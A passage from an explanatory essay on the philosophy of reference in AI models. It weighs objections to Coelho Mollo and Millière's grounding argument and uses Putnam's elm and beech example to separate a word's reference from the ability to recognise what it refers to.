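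Critics have raised several objections to the argument. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding, in which case their success would be no evidence for it. Cojocariu objects that a frog's detectors were selected by feeding and starving, while a chatbot's states were selected by raters who already had their own connection to the world. A child who learns the word "cat" attaches it to earlier experience with cats, but a chatbot, Cojocariu argues, has only the words.

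The frog comparison shows a real difference, but it doesn't show that borrowed connections aren't real. Coelho Mollo and Millière had already granted that the model's link to uranium goes through people, as almost everyone's does. Cojocariu also holds that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from great skill with words. That protects the objection from counterexamples, but it also makes it hard to see what evidence could support it. An image tagger is a slightly different case, because its annotators judged each label against a picture that the network also received.

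Coelho Mollo and Millière have restated and extended the view in the post since the journal version appeared in February 2026. They point to newer robot models trained on images, language and movements together, in which training keeps some states because they help the robot act successfully. They also suggest that what a network represents might not match any human concept, because its training differs so much from a human life. This could be true of Azure, which may have learned a category that no English speaker uses. Shane's phrase about treeless grassiness may be the best English translation available.

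Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a state can have content in a system that understands nothing. So Wolfgang Stegemann's comment on the post, that a thermometer also correlates with temperature without understanding it, doesn't count against their view. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, raises a stronger objection. Engineers also tune the controller in a heating system until its internal states guide it to success, but few people would say that the controller refers to anything. The two conditions may therefore count too many things as referring.

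### Elms and beeches

Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. A person can therefore use a word to refer to something they can't recognise.

The difference affects how to interpret the experiments. The test with four kinds of picture measures recognition, and a model that does badly on it may still use "sheep" to refer to sheep. Counting its false reports as errors about sheep already assumes that the word refers to sheep. A high score doesn't prove reference either. A machine could sort elm planks from beech planks perfectly by weight without having a word for either, and whether its two bins stand for anything depends on which of the theories above is correct.

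Putnam held that to count as having learned "tiger", a person must know roughly what tigers are supposed to be like, even if some real tigers don't fit. Someone who used "elm" for a kind of soup wouldn't be referring to trees at all. It is unclear how much a model has to get right. Most image-language models would pass if a correct definition is enough. The 2018 tagger couldn't define anything, so it could qualify only by how it used the word.

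Putnam knew that he couldn't tell the two trees apart, and would have asked a botanist before cutting one down. A person who knows the limits of their own recognition can use a word safely even if they can't identify what it refers to. By contrast, the invented tagger's score doesn't show whether a sheep was detected or only inferred from the scene, and any such caution has to come from the tagger's designer.
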